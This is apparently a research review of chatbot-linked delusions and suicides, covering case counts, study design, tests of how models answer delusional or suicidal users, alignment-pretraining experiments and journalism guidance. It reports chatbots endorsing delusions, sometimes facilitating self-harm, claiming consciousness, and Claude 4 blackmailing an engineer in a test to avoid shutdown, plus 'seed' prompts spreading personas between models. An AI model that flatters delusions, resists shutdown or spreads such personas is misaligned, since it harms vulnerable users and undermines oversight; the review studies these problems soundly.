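| Bergson and colleagues | Patients receiving mental health care at Vanderbilt | Chatbot use that worsened a diagnosed psychosis | 28 of 215,712 (0.013%) |
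| Aarhus University | Psychiatric patients in one Danish region | Any apparent harm to mental health from chatbot use | 38 of nearly 54,000 (about 0.07%) |
| OpenAI | People using ChatGPT in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | 0.07% of users |
| Morrin and colleagues | People who chose to report harm | A report that described delusions | 102 of 185 (55%) |

The Danish and OpenAI percentages match only by coincidence. The Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients over the whole search period and includes harms such as worsened eating disorders, while OpenAI's is a share of the general public in one week and includes people whose psychosis has nothing to do with ChatGPT. Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figures, but the close match is with the 0.01% of messages, which can't confirm a share of patients.

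Hospital records also miss people who never see a doctor. Only 55 of the 185 reports mentioned seeing a health professional, and 39 mentioned a hospital admission. Others may have received care without mentioning it, and people who contact a support group aren't typical. Even so, the true number of cases is probably well above the number hospitals record.

### How many cases a study would need

Even with perfect records, a hospital the size of Vanderbilt's could not detect a modest effect. Suppose that researchers compare the number of cases in two periods of equal length, before and after a wave of coverage. The number of cases they need in the first period is roughly:

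*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + *r*) / (*r* − 1)²

Here *r* is the rate ratio they hope to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if coverage had no effect, they would wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The term 1 + *r* accounts for chance variation in the counts from both periods.

For a 13% increase, *r* is 1.13, and *n* is 7.84 × 2.13 / 0.13², or about 990 cases. At one case a month, Vanderbilt would need more than 80 years to collect that many, and as long again for the second period. Suicide researchers have a far easier task because the United States has about 4,000 suicides a month.

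Larger increases take fewer cases to detect, about 78 in the first period for a 50% increase and about 24 for a doubling. A comparison of one year with the next at Vanderbilt would have a good chance of detecting a change only if cases rose to about two and a half times the first year's number. So the lack of a visible jump at any one hospital is weak evidence against contagion.

Combining data from about 80 hospitals of Vanderbilt's size would provide enough cases in a year, but it would not remove ascertainment bias. If doctors at all of them became slightly more likely to ask about chatbots, the study would show a statistically significant increase in cases even if no more people had become ill.

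### What else changed at the same time

Researchers would also have to separate the effects of coverage from the effects of changes in the chatbots. The harms in Morrin and colleagues' sample clustered in one half-year. OpenAI's sycophantic update came in that same half-year, and so did the prominent newspaper stories of June and July 2025 that *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) lists.

The same problem affects any fall in cases later in the year. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported OpenAI's September announcement that it was starting to send some sensitive conversations to models that reason before they reply. In October, OpenAI said that an updated default model gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations. If fewer people developed delusions that winter, the cause might be press warnings or the new models.

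Growth in use can look like contagion. ChatGPT went from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 900 million by February 2026. If the risk to each user stayed the same, that growth would raise the number of cases by 12.5%, nearly as much as the 13% in the calculation above. More use also means more coincidences. In an American Psychological Association survey covered in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, 77% of psychologists said their patients used AI. When use is this common, many people who become psychotic will have used a chatbot even if it played no part in their illness.

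The effect of lawsuits on the number of recorded cases is the hardest to separate from the effect of coverage. According to Nielsen and Osler, lawsuits against Character.AI in 2024 and 2025 prompted much of the media attention. A lawsuit can also increase the number of known cases without press coverage, because lawyers look for other affected families and those families search old chat histories. Cases found this way may have begun years earlier, so researchers should date them by when the person fell ill, not when the case was reported.

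### A study that could tell them apart

No published study seems to have directly tested whether coverage of chatbot cases leads to more cases. We don't even know how often such cases normally occur, which is why Morrin and colleagues want researchers to start tracking new ones as they occur.

A good test would find cases in a way that doesn't depend on what doctors have read. Hospitals in several countries could ask every patient with a new episode of psychosis the same questions about chatbot use, starting months before the coverage under study. Interviewers would also ask when the symptoms began and whether the patient had already seen stories about chatbot cases. With the patient's permission, researchers could check the answers against chat logs, which show when heavy use began and sometimes when the user first mentioned a story.

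Comparing regions would help to separate coverage from changes in the chatbots. Companies often release a new model in many countries at about the same time, while a major story in Danish newspapers has few readers in Spain. Researchers could fit an equation such as:

log(expected new cases in a region each month) = log(chatbot users) + region + month + effect × coverage

The "region" term controls for lasting differences between places, and the "month" term controls for anything that affects every region at once, such as a new version of ChatGPT. The number of users controls for growth in use. The coverage measure should include only stories about cases elsewhere, because a local case leads to local coverage, which could then be mistaken for the cause of the case.

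The study would then compare the answers to the standard questions with the notes that doctors write anyway:

| Main effect of coverage | Chatbot cases found by asking everyone | Chatbot cases in ordinary notes | All new psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people fall ill | Rise | Rise | Rises |
| Warnings prevent illness | Fall | Could rise or fall | Falls |
| Existing delusions take up a new theme | Rise | Rise | Unchanged |
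| Doctors record more cases | Unchanged | Rise | Unchanged |

This could separate better recording from the other effects fairly well. Telling new illness from a new theme would be much harder, because chatbot cases are a small part of all psychosis. If chatbots were involved in 5% of new cases and coverage increased those cases by 13%, total psychosis would rise by only 0.65%. Detecting that would take about 370,000 cases in the first period. The chat logs would be more useful. If patients who had been well began spending long nights with a chatbot after reading a story, and their symptoms started only later, coverage would be a plausible cause.

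OpenAI could overcome the shortage of cases. At its estimated rate, a country with 1.4 million weekly users would have about 990 flagged users every week. But the company warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, so it would have to apply the same detection system to conversations from before and after the coverage. Clinicians would also need to check a sample of the flagged conversations, because a healthy user who asks ChatGPT about a news story on delusions might be flagged too.

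## What happens when a chatbot discusses these cases with a user

Someone who reads about a chatbot case can ask a chatbot about it. A man who has spent weeks developing a theory with ChatGPT might read about Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whose mathematical discovery turned out to be a delusion, and ask ChatGPT whether the same thing is happening to him. Like the article, the answer could protect or harm him, but it would reach him very differently, as a reply from the chatbot he developed the theory with.

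### How a chatbot's account differs from an article

People who fear being called psychotic may hide their chatbot use from relatives and doctors, but they can still raise the subject privately with a chatbot. The drawback is that nobody else sees the answer. A relative can read the same article as the man and talk it over with him, but if ChatGPT tells him that Brooks was right all along, there may be no one to disagree.

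Unlike an article, a chatbot can fit its account of a case to what the user has said, which can make a warning much more specific. In tests reported in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 reminded a fictional user that he had called the chatbot the only part of reality he was certain of, and told him that this was a red flag for over-reliance. Reassurance can be just as specific, and it can mislead without including a lie. In the mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, a chatbot that can state only true facts still leads users into false beliefs by choosing facts that support those beliefs. An accurate account of Brooks's case could likewise mention only the ways in which the user differs from Brooks.

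Tailoring the conversation to the user adds a further risk when the story is about a suicide. People who die by suicide after such a story often resemble its subject, so a chatbot that lists what a lonely teenager has in common with a boy who died could put the teenager in danger by making them identify with him more strongly.

Follow-up questions let users clear up a misunderstanding or find out how someone recovered. They also let users keep asking until they get an answer they like, or ask for a detail that an editor left out, such as a method. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his 30s who asked ChatGPT what mania was, probably while he was in an emergency department with that condition. ChatGPT correctly replied that people with mania usually lose insight, but it treated his question as a sign that he still had insight.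 He turned down antipsychotic medication at first, partly because of the chatbot's advice. This is only one case, and heavy drug use was the more likely cause of his illness, but it shows how a correct fact about an illness can lead a patient to think he doesn't have it.

Most people who read an article about a suicide aren't suicidal at that moment, but a user may ask a chatbot about the same death minutes after telling it that they want to die. The chatbot's reply could then do more harm than any article, or more good if it gives a crisis line number.

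Finally, the chatbot is the kind of system the story is about. Some users trust it more than they trust their families, so a warning from it may be unusually persuasive, as one from Google's Gemini was for Brooks. But a user who thinks ChatGPT is conscious may decide that OpenAI is forcing it to deny this. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that users with delusions often feared that someone would erase "their" conscious chatbot. OpenAI also has an interest in how ChatGPT describes a death when the family is suing the company over it, although there is no evidence that this affects the answers.

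### Replies to delusional users

Researchers have mostly tested how chatbots reply when users express their own delusions. Those results are still relevant because a chatbot that affirms a user's delusion is unlikely to give that user a sound account of someone else's.

An early study, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), tested eight models on 16 scenarios of 12 turns each and found that all of them tended to perpetuate delusions. Later tests used longer conversations and found large differences between models.

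In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. The researchers then tested how five models replied to new messages from Lee, such as a request for help hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist. They included none of the earlier conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, and presented the chatbot's side as the tested model's own. Human raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and on safe behaviour, such as challenging it or suggesting outside help.

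The average risk scores were 1.91 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 1.60 for Gemini 3 Pro, 1.51 for GPT-4o, 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for GPT-5.2 Instant. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the other four models came out within a month of each other in late 2025, so a recent release did not guarantee safety. The differences between models grew with a longer conversation history. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, while GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 with the first 50 turns. Most of the scores are based on a single reply to each message, and all of them concern one fictional user.

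*DelusionEval* uses real conversations instead. Its researchers took 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 people who had reported harm. Each model wrote its own reply to every user message in them, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the replies showed certain behaviours:

| Model | Replies that endorsed a delusion | Replies that discouraged self-harm | Replies that facilitated self-harm |
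|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot (mostly GPT-4o) | 85.4% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 25.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 7.0% |

The researchers picked different conversations for each behaviour, so models in the table can be compared only within a column. They picked conversations in which the original chatbot had shown the behaviour, which makes that chatbot's figures unusually high. Each self-harm figure comes from only five or six people, and the automated judge agreed with human raters only about four times in five.

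Newer models generally did better. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed them about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-4o endorsed them twice as often as its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo (18.5%), Claude Opus 4.7 was no better than the older and smaller Haiku 4.5, and Grok 4.20 was worse than GPT-4o. Companies have released newer models since, so the table is better evidence of how much models can differ than of how today's chatbots behave.

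The two studies found different effects of long conversations. Nicholls and colleagues found that the safer models became safer as the history grew, whereas in *DelusionEval* more history made GPT-5.4 somewhat more likely to produce delusional content. This may be because Lee's history contained increasingly obvious signs of illness that a good model could use, while in real histories the signs may be weaker and mixed with much more ordinary or flattering talk. The results from real conversations probably better predict how a chatbot would respond to someone months into a delusion.

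### Replies to suicidal users

In 2025, a team led by Ryan McBain asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to questions in the lowest risk category and never to those in the highest, but they didn't reliably distinguish the intermediate levels. The models are now out of date, and the team asked each question without any earlier conversation.

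Later tests suggest that both the models and the testing have improved. On the real conversations in *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70% of replies, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4's other replies aren't all failures, since a user who has mentioned suicide may go on to write about something else. But when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the history, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that discouraged self-harm fell from 70.0% to 58.9%. A model that handles a single question well may therefore do worse with a user who has been talking to it for weeks.

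Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who had reported harm, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. They found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. In about 10%, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. These people had come forward because something went wrong, so the figures can't show how often ChatGPT failed suicidal users in general.

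Models can also miss suicidal thoughts that a user expresses indirectly. In one message, Lee described his death as a kind of graduation. GPT-4o and Grok treated the idea as a positive step, and Grok did so again in four of five repeats. Gemini objected but accepted the delusion, arguing that death would cut his connection to the system instead of freeing him. Claude challenged the metaphor itself. A user who has absorbed a romantic account of someone else's death might write much as Lee did.

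### The missing studies of reported cases

No published study seems to have tested how chatbots discuss a death or delusion reported in the news, or how such a discussion affects the user. Researchers have mainly used reported cases as source material for their studies. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) and *Lost in Delusion*, for example, turned them into simulated users for models to talk to.

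A single message in the study by Nicholls and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. At the end of Lee's conversation, the researchers told each model that Lee was fictional but that the dialogue reflected case reports of real users in crisis, and asked it to evaluate its own performance. GPT-4o's answer was a defense of the conversation as an effort to promote mental well-being. Gemini's answer was an admission that it had missed a mental health crisis and had reinforced the delusions and made them more systematic.

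Gemini described the conversation accurately, but its other replies had been reinforcing Lee's delusions. A model can apparently describe the problem well to an outsider and still contribute to it when talking to an affected user. So a sensible answer to "What is AI psychosis?" in a new conversation is weak evidence that the model would answer as well after three weeks of reinforcing a user's delusions.

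Researchers could test this by adding the same question about a news story to several existing conversations: one with a healthy user, one with a user developing a delusion and one with a suicidal user. They could compare how accurate the chatbot's replies are, what they leave out and whether the chatbot tells the user that his own case is different. Studies of users would still be needed to find out how the replies affect people.

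### Does raising the subject of suicide do harm?

The evidence is much better on whether asking people about suicide prompts suicidal thoughts. In 2005, a team led by Madelyn Gould reported a randomised trial with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Half answered a survey that included questions about suicide, and the other half answered the same survey without them. Two days later, 4.7% of the students who had seen the questions and 3.9% of the others reported suicidal thoughts since the first survey, a difference well within chance. Among students at higher risk, including those with symptoms of depression or a past suicide attempt, those who had seen the questions were no more distressed or suicidal than those who hadn't. The trial rules out a large effect but not a very small one.

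A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues covered 13 studies of adults and adolescents, and none found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked about them. A 2018 meta-analysis by Blades and colleagues found a small decrease.

These findings are good evidence that a chatbot can safely ask a distressed user whether they are thinking about suicide, although the studies tested questions from researchers and clinicians. They are much weaker evidence that it can safely tell that user about someone else's death. Research on news reports is more relevant there, because the user is hearing about a person they can identify with rather than describing their own state. Moore and colleagues similarly note that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, but warn that indulging fantasies about suicide may make things worse.

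### Can a chatbot talk someone out of a false belief?

A chatbot can weaken some beliefs by arguing against them. In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Participants then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against it with evidence. After three rounds, their belief had fallen by about 20% on average, and it was still lower two months later. Talking to the model about an unrelated subject had little effect.

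Delusions are harder to dispel than conspiracy theories. Many conspiracy theories make claims about public events, so the model can cite facts that bear on them, but no public record shows whether ChatGPT has chosen one man for a mission. Delusions are also fixed beliefs by definition. And the experiment used a model to change people's minds, while a sycophantic chatbot reinforces what they already believe. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cites research in which sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence.

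In *AI Psychosis: Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's replies based on signs of delusion in the user's latest messages. Delusion-related language then escalated much less over the rest of the conversation. This is encouraging, but a person can still hold a delusion after they stop talking about it.

This evidence suggests that a chatbot could help people who hold an unusual belief but still have doubts. The Human Line Project has also had the most success with these people. There is no good evidence yet that a chatbot can shift a firm delusion.

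### Telling a user about "AI psychosis"

A chatbot could also raise the subject itself, by telling a user that his beliefs resemble reported cases. Whether that helps probably depends a great deal on when it happens. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The fictional user starts out stressed by work and curious about articles on surveillance, and gradually becomes psychotic. Four psychology students rated when each model began to describe his experiences as a possible mental health problem:

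| Model | First described a possible mental health problem | First advised stepping away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Day 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never |

On day 3, the user had said only that he had slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices. Many healthy people who have just read about surveillance might say the same. Sterna and colleagues count Haiku's early reaction as a possible harm in itself, because the model had not yet tried to explain the experience or help the user test it against reality. Waiting until day 22 also has a drawback, since it gives the user three weeks to build on the belief. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so we can't tell from the study whether any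 of these replies would have helped him.

The main argument for mentioning reported cases is that it could prompt doubt, as Brooks's story did for an Ohio engineer whom ChatGPT had praised much as it had praised Brooks. A chatbot could point out such a resemblance in the same conversation as the praise, so the user wouldn't have to come across a news story first. Moore and colleagues also argue that having words for what happened can help people come forward.

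But the account could also bring up the subject of chatbot consciousness. A user who hears about people who "awakened" a chatbot may ask whether it really was conscious. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the odds that a chatbot would soon claim or imply sentience were 2.3 times higher after a user had treated it as a person. Conversations also went on more than 50% longer after such claims. These are correlations, and users who are already absorbed may both invite the claims and keep talking. Still, a model that is inclined to claim consciousness could draw a user who mentions a cautionary story into the kind of conversation the story warns about.

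The user may also make the term "AI psychosis" part of the delusion. When Lee asked for help with a letter telling his family about the simulation, Gemini correctly predicted that they would see signs of a breakdown, but used this as a reason not to tell them. A user who already knows the term can use it to explain why doctors and relatives will refuse to believe him.

Shame is another risk. A user who comes to the same painful realisation as Brooks while alone at night may have nobody to call, and the word "psychosis" could make the shame worse. "AI psychosis" also isn't a recognised diagnosis, so if a chatbot told a user he had it, no doctor could confirm it.

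The user may also leave the conversation, which is a good result if he goes to bed or calls a friend. But Nicholls and colleagues suspect that people who feel dismissed may reject the advice or look for a more agreeable chatbot. They think a model can reduce this risk by admitting that it helped build the belief and staying warm while it directs the user to other people. Claude Opus 4.5 often did this with Lee. However, the same warmth could keep a user attached to the chatbot, and nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

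Mentioning a reported case seems most likely to help a user who has started to wonder whether something is wrong, particularly if the chatbot points to a specific resemblance instead of applying the label. With a user who has no doubts, the mention is less likely to help and more likely to become part of the delusion. AI companies could check this in their records by comparing similar users over the week after a chatbot either mentioned such cases or didn't. The companies could see whether users spent fewer hours in conversation and whether the delusional messages stopped, but not whether someone who left had recovered or moved to another company's chatbot.

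## Whether models learn harmful behaviour from reading about it

Coverage can also reach a chatbot during training, long before a user asks about it. Developers train models on internet text, which now includes news stories about chatbot delusions, court filings that quote the conversations, and forum posts by the people involved. If a model learns from this text that chatbots tell users they have been chosen, it might start telling users the same thing.

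This can't explain the first cases, which came before the coverage, so the concern is about later models.

### How a model could pick up the behaviour

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. To predict a news story in which ChatGPT praises a man's theory, the model has to learn what a chatbot in that situation tends to write.

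When a developer has a model write as an AI assistant, the model draws on what it has learned about AI assistants. It can adopt a behaviour it has read about without having seen examples of it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

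Finally, developers train the model on example conversations and reward good replies. This stage, called post-training, may remove what the model picked up earlier, but it may not do so in situations the examples don't cover.

Something similar apparently happened in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 4. Anthropic had published transcripts of an experiment in which a model behaved deceptively. According to Transformer, the company later found that Claude 4 sometimes adopted that deceptive persona during training, probably because it had learned from the transcripts, and needed extra measures to stop it. Court filings about deaths and delusions linked to chatbots also contain transcripts.

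A persona can also become well known through leaks and press coverage, as "Sydney", the codename of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, did in early 2023. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collected 4,536 fairy tales from 12 models. Some of them received only the instruction "You are Sydney", to bring out what they had absorbed about the persona. But fairy tales can't show whether a model would treat a vulnerable user badly.

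### What happened when researchers changed the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, and only the text about AI differed. The first model got ordinary web text, and the second got web text with nearly everything about AI removed. The other two got ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Some of these documents took the form of news articles.

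The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between a good action and a "misaligned" one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
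|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples had little effect. The rate rose by six points in scenarios where the model had trained on thousands of matching documents, and didn't rise in the others. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the six points may be ordinary variation between training runs. Removing text about AI made a bigger difference, but the filter took out neutral and favourable text as well as stories about dangerous machines, so it is unclear which kind was responsible.

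Post-training further weakened the case against bad examples. After it, when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained with bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily when the model has seen a lot of it. However, when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training.

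An earlier experiment at Anthropic is closer to the chatbot cases because it measured sycophancy. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating, but didn't demonstrate it. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses. In a smaller model that went through simple further training, the documents about reward hacking also increased political sycophancy. More realistic post-training removed nearly all the serious deception and cheating. After one post-training method, the change in sycophancy was no longer significant, and after others it was weaker.

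### Does the effect matter in commercial models?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated part of the work by Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers added 340 million tokens of the good or bad documents after pretraining, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. On the original scenarios, the good documents still helped and the bad ones still hurt, but less than before. In more realistic conversations, the two versions usually did about equally well, and both did at least as well as a version trained on neither set. Tests in which the models carried out tasks showed no consistent difference.

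OpenAI left out safety training, so that can't have erased the difference. The company acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents might have had more effect earlier in training. Still, this is the best evidence on a model of commercial size, and it suggests that training on documents about bad behaviour has little effect on how a model ordinarily behaves.

In a test with a fictional scenario, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic said the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). The research behind that statement, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower conclusion. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, but in the test it acted through software tools. Kutasov and colleagues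 think the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

In experiments, researchers reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs. This shows that stories about AIs behaving well can help, but not that stories about AIs behaving badly caused the blackmail, because the researchers never removed those stories.

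### From evil machines to chatbot delusions

None of these experiments used stories of chatbot delusions. Tice and colleagues included sycophancy among their scenarios, and Hu and colleagues tested whether a model would echo a user's politics, but neither tested a chatbot with a user who was losing touch with reality.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training influences a model much more than its pretraining text does, and that sycophancy usually comes from developers rewarding replies that people liked. This fits GPT-4o, which became sycophantic without any coverage to learn from. The group also calls any one text "a drop in the ocean", though it has an interest in the question because it publishes scenarios about dangerous AI.

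All the coverage combined is small compared with the amounts in these experiments. The 1% that Tice and colleagues added during the main stage of pretraining was 5 billion tokens, or nearly 4 million 1,000-word articles at about 1,300 tokens each. Commercial models train on far more text, so coverage would be a smaller share of their training data. Hu and colleagues saw most of their effect within 59 million tokens, or about 45,000 articles, but they trained the model on this text in a separate stage, without the rest of the internet's text mixed in.

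Coverage might have more influence than its volume suggests because it usually names ChatGPT. An expert whom AI Futures Project consulted thinks that text about a particular model is more worrying than text about AI in general, because a later model may identify with the one described. But Claude behaved better under its own name, perhaps because its safety training was tied to that name.

Results from newer models are somewhat reassuring. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o, even though OpenAI presumably trained it on much more of the coverage. But OpenAI was also working to reduce such endorsements, which could have hidden a small harmful effect of the coverage. To measure that effect, researchers could train one copy of a model on news stories about chatbot delusions and another on the same number of stories about something else. They could then give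 both copies the same post-training and compare their responses in the same conversations with delusional users.

### Personas that spread through posts

A chatbot's behaviour can also spread without new training, if one user posts a prompt and another pastes it into a new conversation. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes this happening on Reddit. Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts by hand, possibly thousands, and found many users who believed they had "awakened" a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. They posted long texts, mostly written by the chatbot, about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness. There were almost no such posts before January 2025, and they became much more common in early April.

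Some users shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others shared "spores", longer records that let a particular persona continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced such a persona. In the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed. Many of the longer texts had the stated purpose of getting these ideas into the training data of future models.

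Lopez goes beyond these observations and suggests that the personas persuade users to promote the personas' own interests. Lopez compares them to parasites, which can spread without intending to, but also considers whether some personas act deliberately. The main evidence for deliberate action is that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, apparently independently. But they were all using much the same model, which could have produced similar text for each of them without having any goal. They may also have read one another's posts.

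One commenter objected that the users' beliefs explain the spread better than anything about the personas. Someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped in ChatGPT has an ordinary reason to copy and share its messages. Lopez replied that a parasite with a willing host is still a parasite, and that many users were also acting out of an inflated sense of importance that the chatbot had encouraged.

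Nobody knows how common any of this is. Lopez, who searched for striking accounts, calls it "very consistent" for the persona to start a project such as spreading seeds, whereas CivAI's *Parasitic AI* gives a figure of about 30% of cases. Lopez also regards psychosis as the exception among these users, so the number of such posts does not measure how many users have delusions.

Text like this may spread even if no human believes in it. *Mind Viruses* (2026) evolved prompts that pass from one AI agent to another. The successful ones often mentioned resonance, consciousness and persistence, much like the Reddit posts. Models may be especially prone to repeat these themes, or they may have learned them from the posts.

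Seeds are a more immediate concern than training data because they work on models that people already use. They could also cause contagion in the strict sense if a user read about other people's awakenings, tried a seed and then developed a delusion. Lopez's transcripts make this plausible, but nobody has traced a case from a post to a diagnosis.

### Filtering, good examples and later training

Lopez wants AI companies to leave the spiral texts out of training data. Removing seeds and copied personas would do little harm, since a model hardly needs thousands of them to learn what happened. Removing all coverage of chatbot delusions would do much more. If a user asked about Allan Brooks, the model might answer that no such case existed. It could look the case up online, but without prompting it would be less likely to recognise that a user who has "awakened" a chatbot resembles people in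 earlier cases. Psychiatric texts would still teach it to recognise a delusion, but not that a chatbot's own praise could be reinforcing one.

Broad filtering can also backfire. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from a model's training data, the model scored higher than the unfiltered one on a test of traits such as psychopathy, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave. According to Transformer, filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic text. Developers could instead label examples of harmful behaviour as bad during training, so that the model learns about the behaviour without treating it as normal.

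In July 2026, Anthropic described another approach, which stores sensitive knowledge in separate parts of a model that developers can switch on or off. This suits knowledge that few users need, such as how to make a weapon. The approach is less suitable for knowledge about chatbot delusions, which would be most useful in conversations with vulnerable users, where imitation would also do the most harm.

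Adding good examples looks better than filtering. In the work by Tice and colleagues, it reduced misaligned choices to 9%, compared with 31% for filtering, and lowered average scores on general ability tests by only two to four percentage points. Many of the good documents described an AI that considered the harmful action and rejected it, so the model still learned what the harm looked like. A similar document about delusions might show a chatbot noticing that it has been flattering a user for weeks, admitting this and encouraging him to call his sister.

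The kind of example may matter. Tice and colleagues got poor results from fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. Fiction worked well for Kutasov and colleagues, who used larger models and stories that explained the AI's reasoning. OpenAI's results cast doubt on whether good examples in either form will be enough.

Post-training is the remedy with the most evidence behind it, and it doesn't require keeping information from the model. Its weakness is that it can fail in situations the training didn't cover, which for Claude 4 were tasks with software tools. For delusions, the gap may be conversations that last for weeks. Many of the reported harms developed in such conversations, which are expensive to reproduce in training.

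## What guidance for journalists follows from the evidence

Journalists decide what goes into a story, though they can't control how a chatbot retells it or what a later model learns from it. Suicide researchers have long advised journalists on what to leave out, and much of that advice fits a death that followed chatbot use. Some of it fits badly, because these stories often accuse a company of selling a dangerous product, and the details researchers want left out may be evidence for that accusation.

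### How journalists report the cases now

Chung and colleagues coded 71 articles about 36 cases, and only 18 of the articles listed a helpline or similar resource. Some of the other 53 were about people who went to hospital with delusions, for whom a suicide helpline is less relevant. But 35 articles reported a suicide, so even if all 18 were among these, 17 articles about suicides listed no such resource.

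The researchers rated 29 headlines as alarmist, meaning they emphasised danger, catastrophe or an imminent threat, and another 8 as moral panic. The articles were worded more carefully. Of the 61 coded for causal language, 33 used "alleged", 14 "contributed to" and only 5 "caused". Even so, 45 of the 61 attributed the harm mainly to the chatbot's behaviour, and just 4 of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation. Twelve articles explicitly reported a history of mental health problems, so at least eight of them did not treat that history as part of the explanation.

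Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 coded articles, relatives' accounts in 8, lawsuits in 7, and police or medical records in 1.

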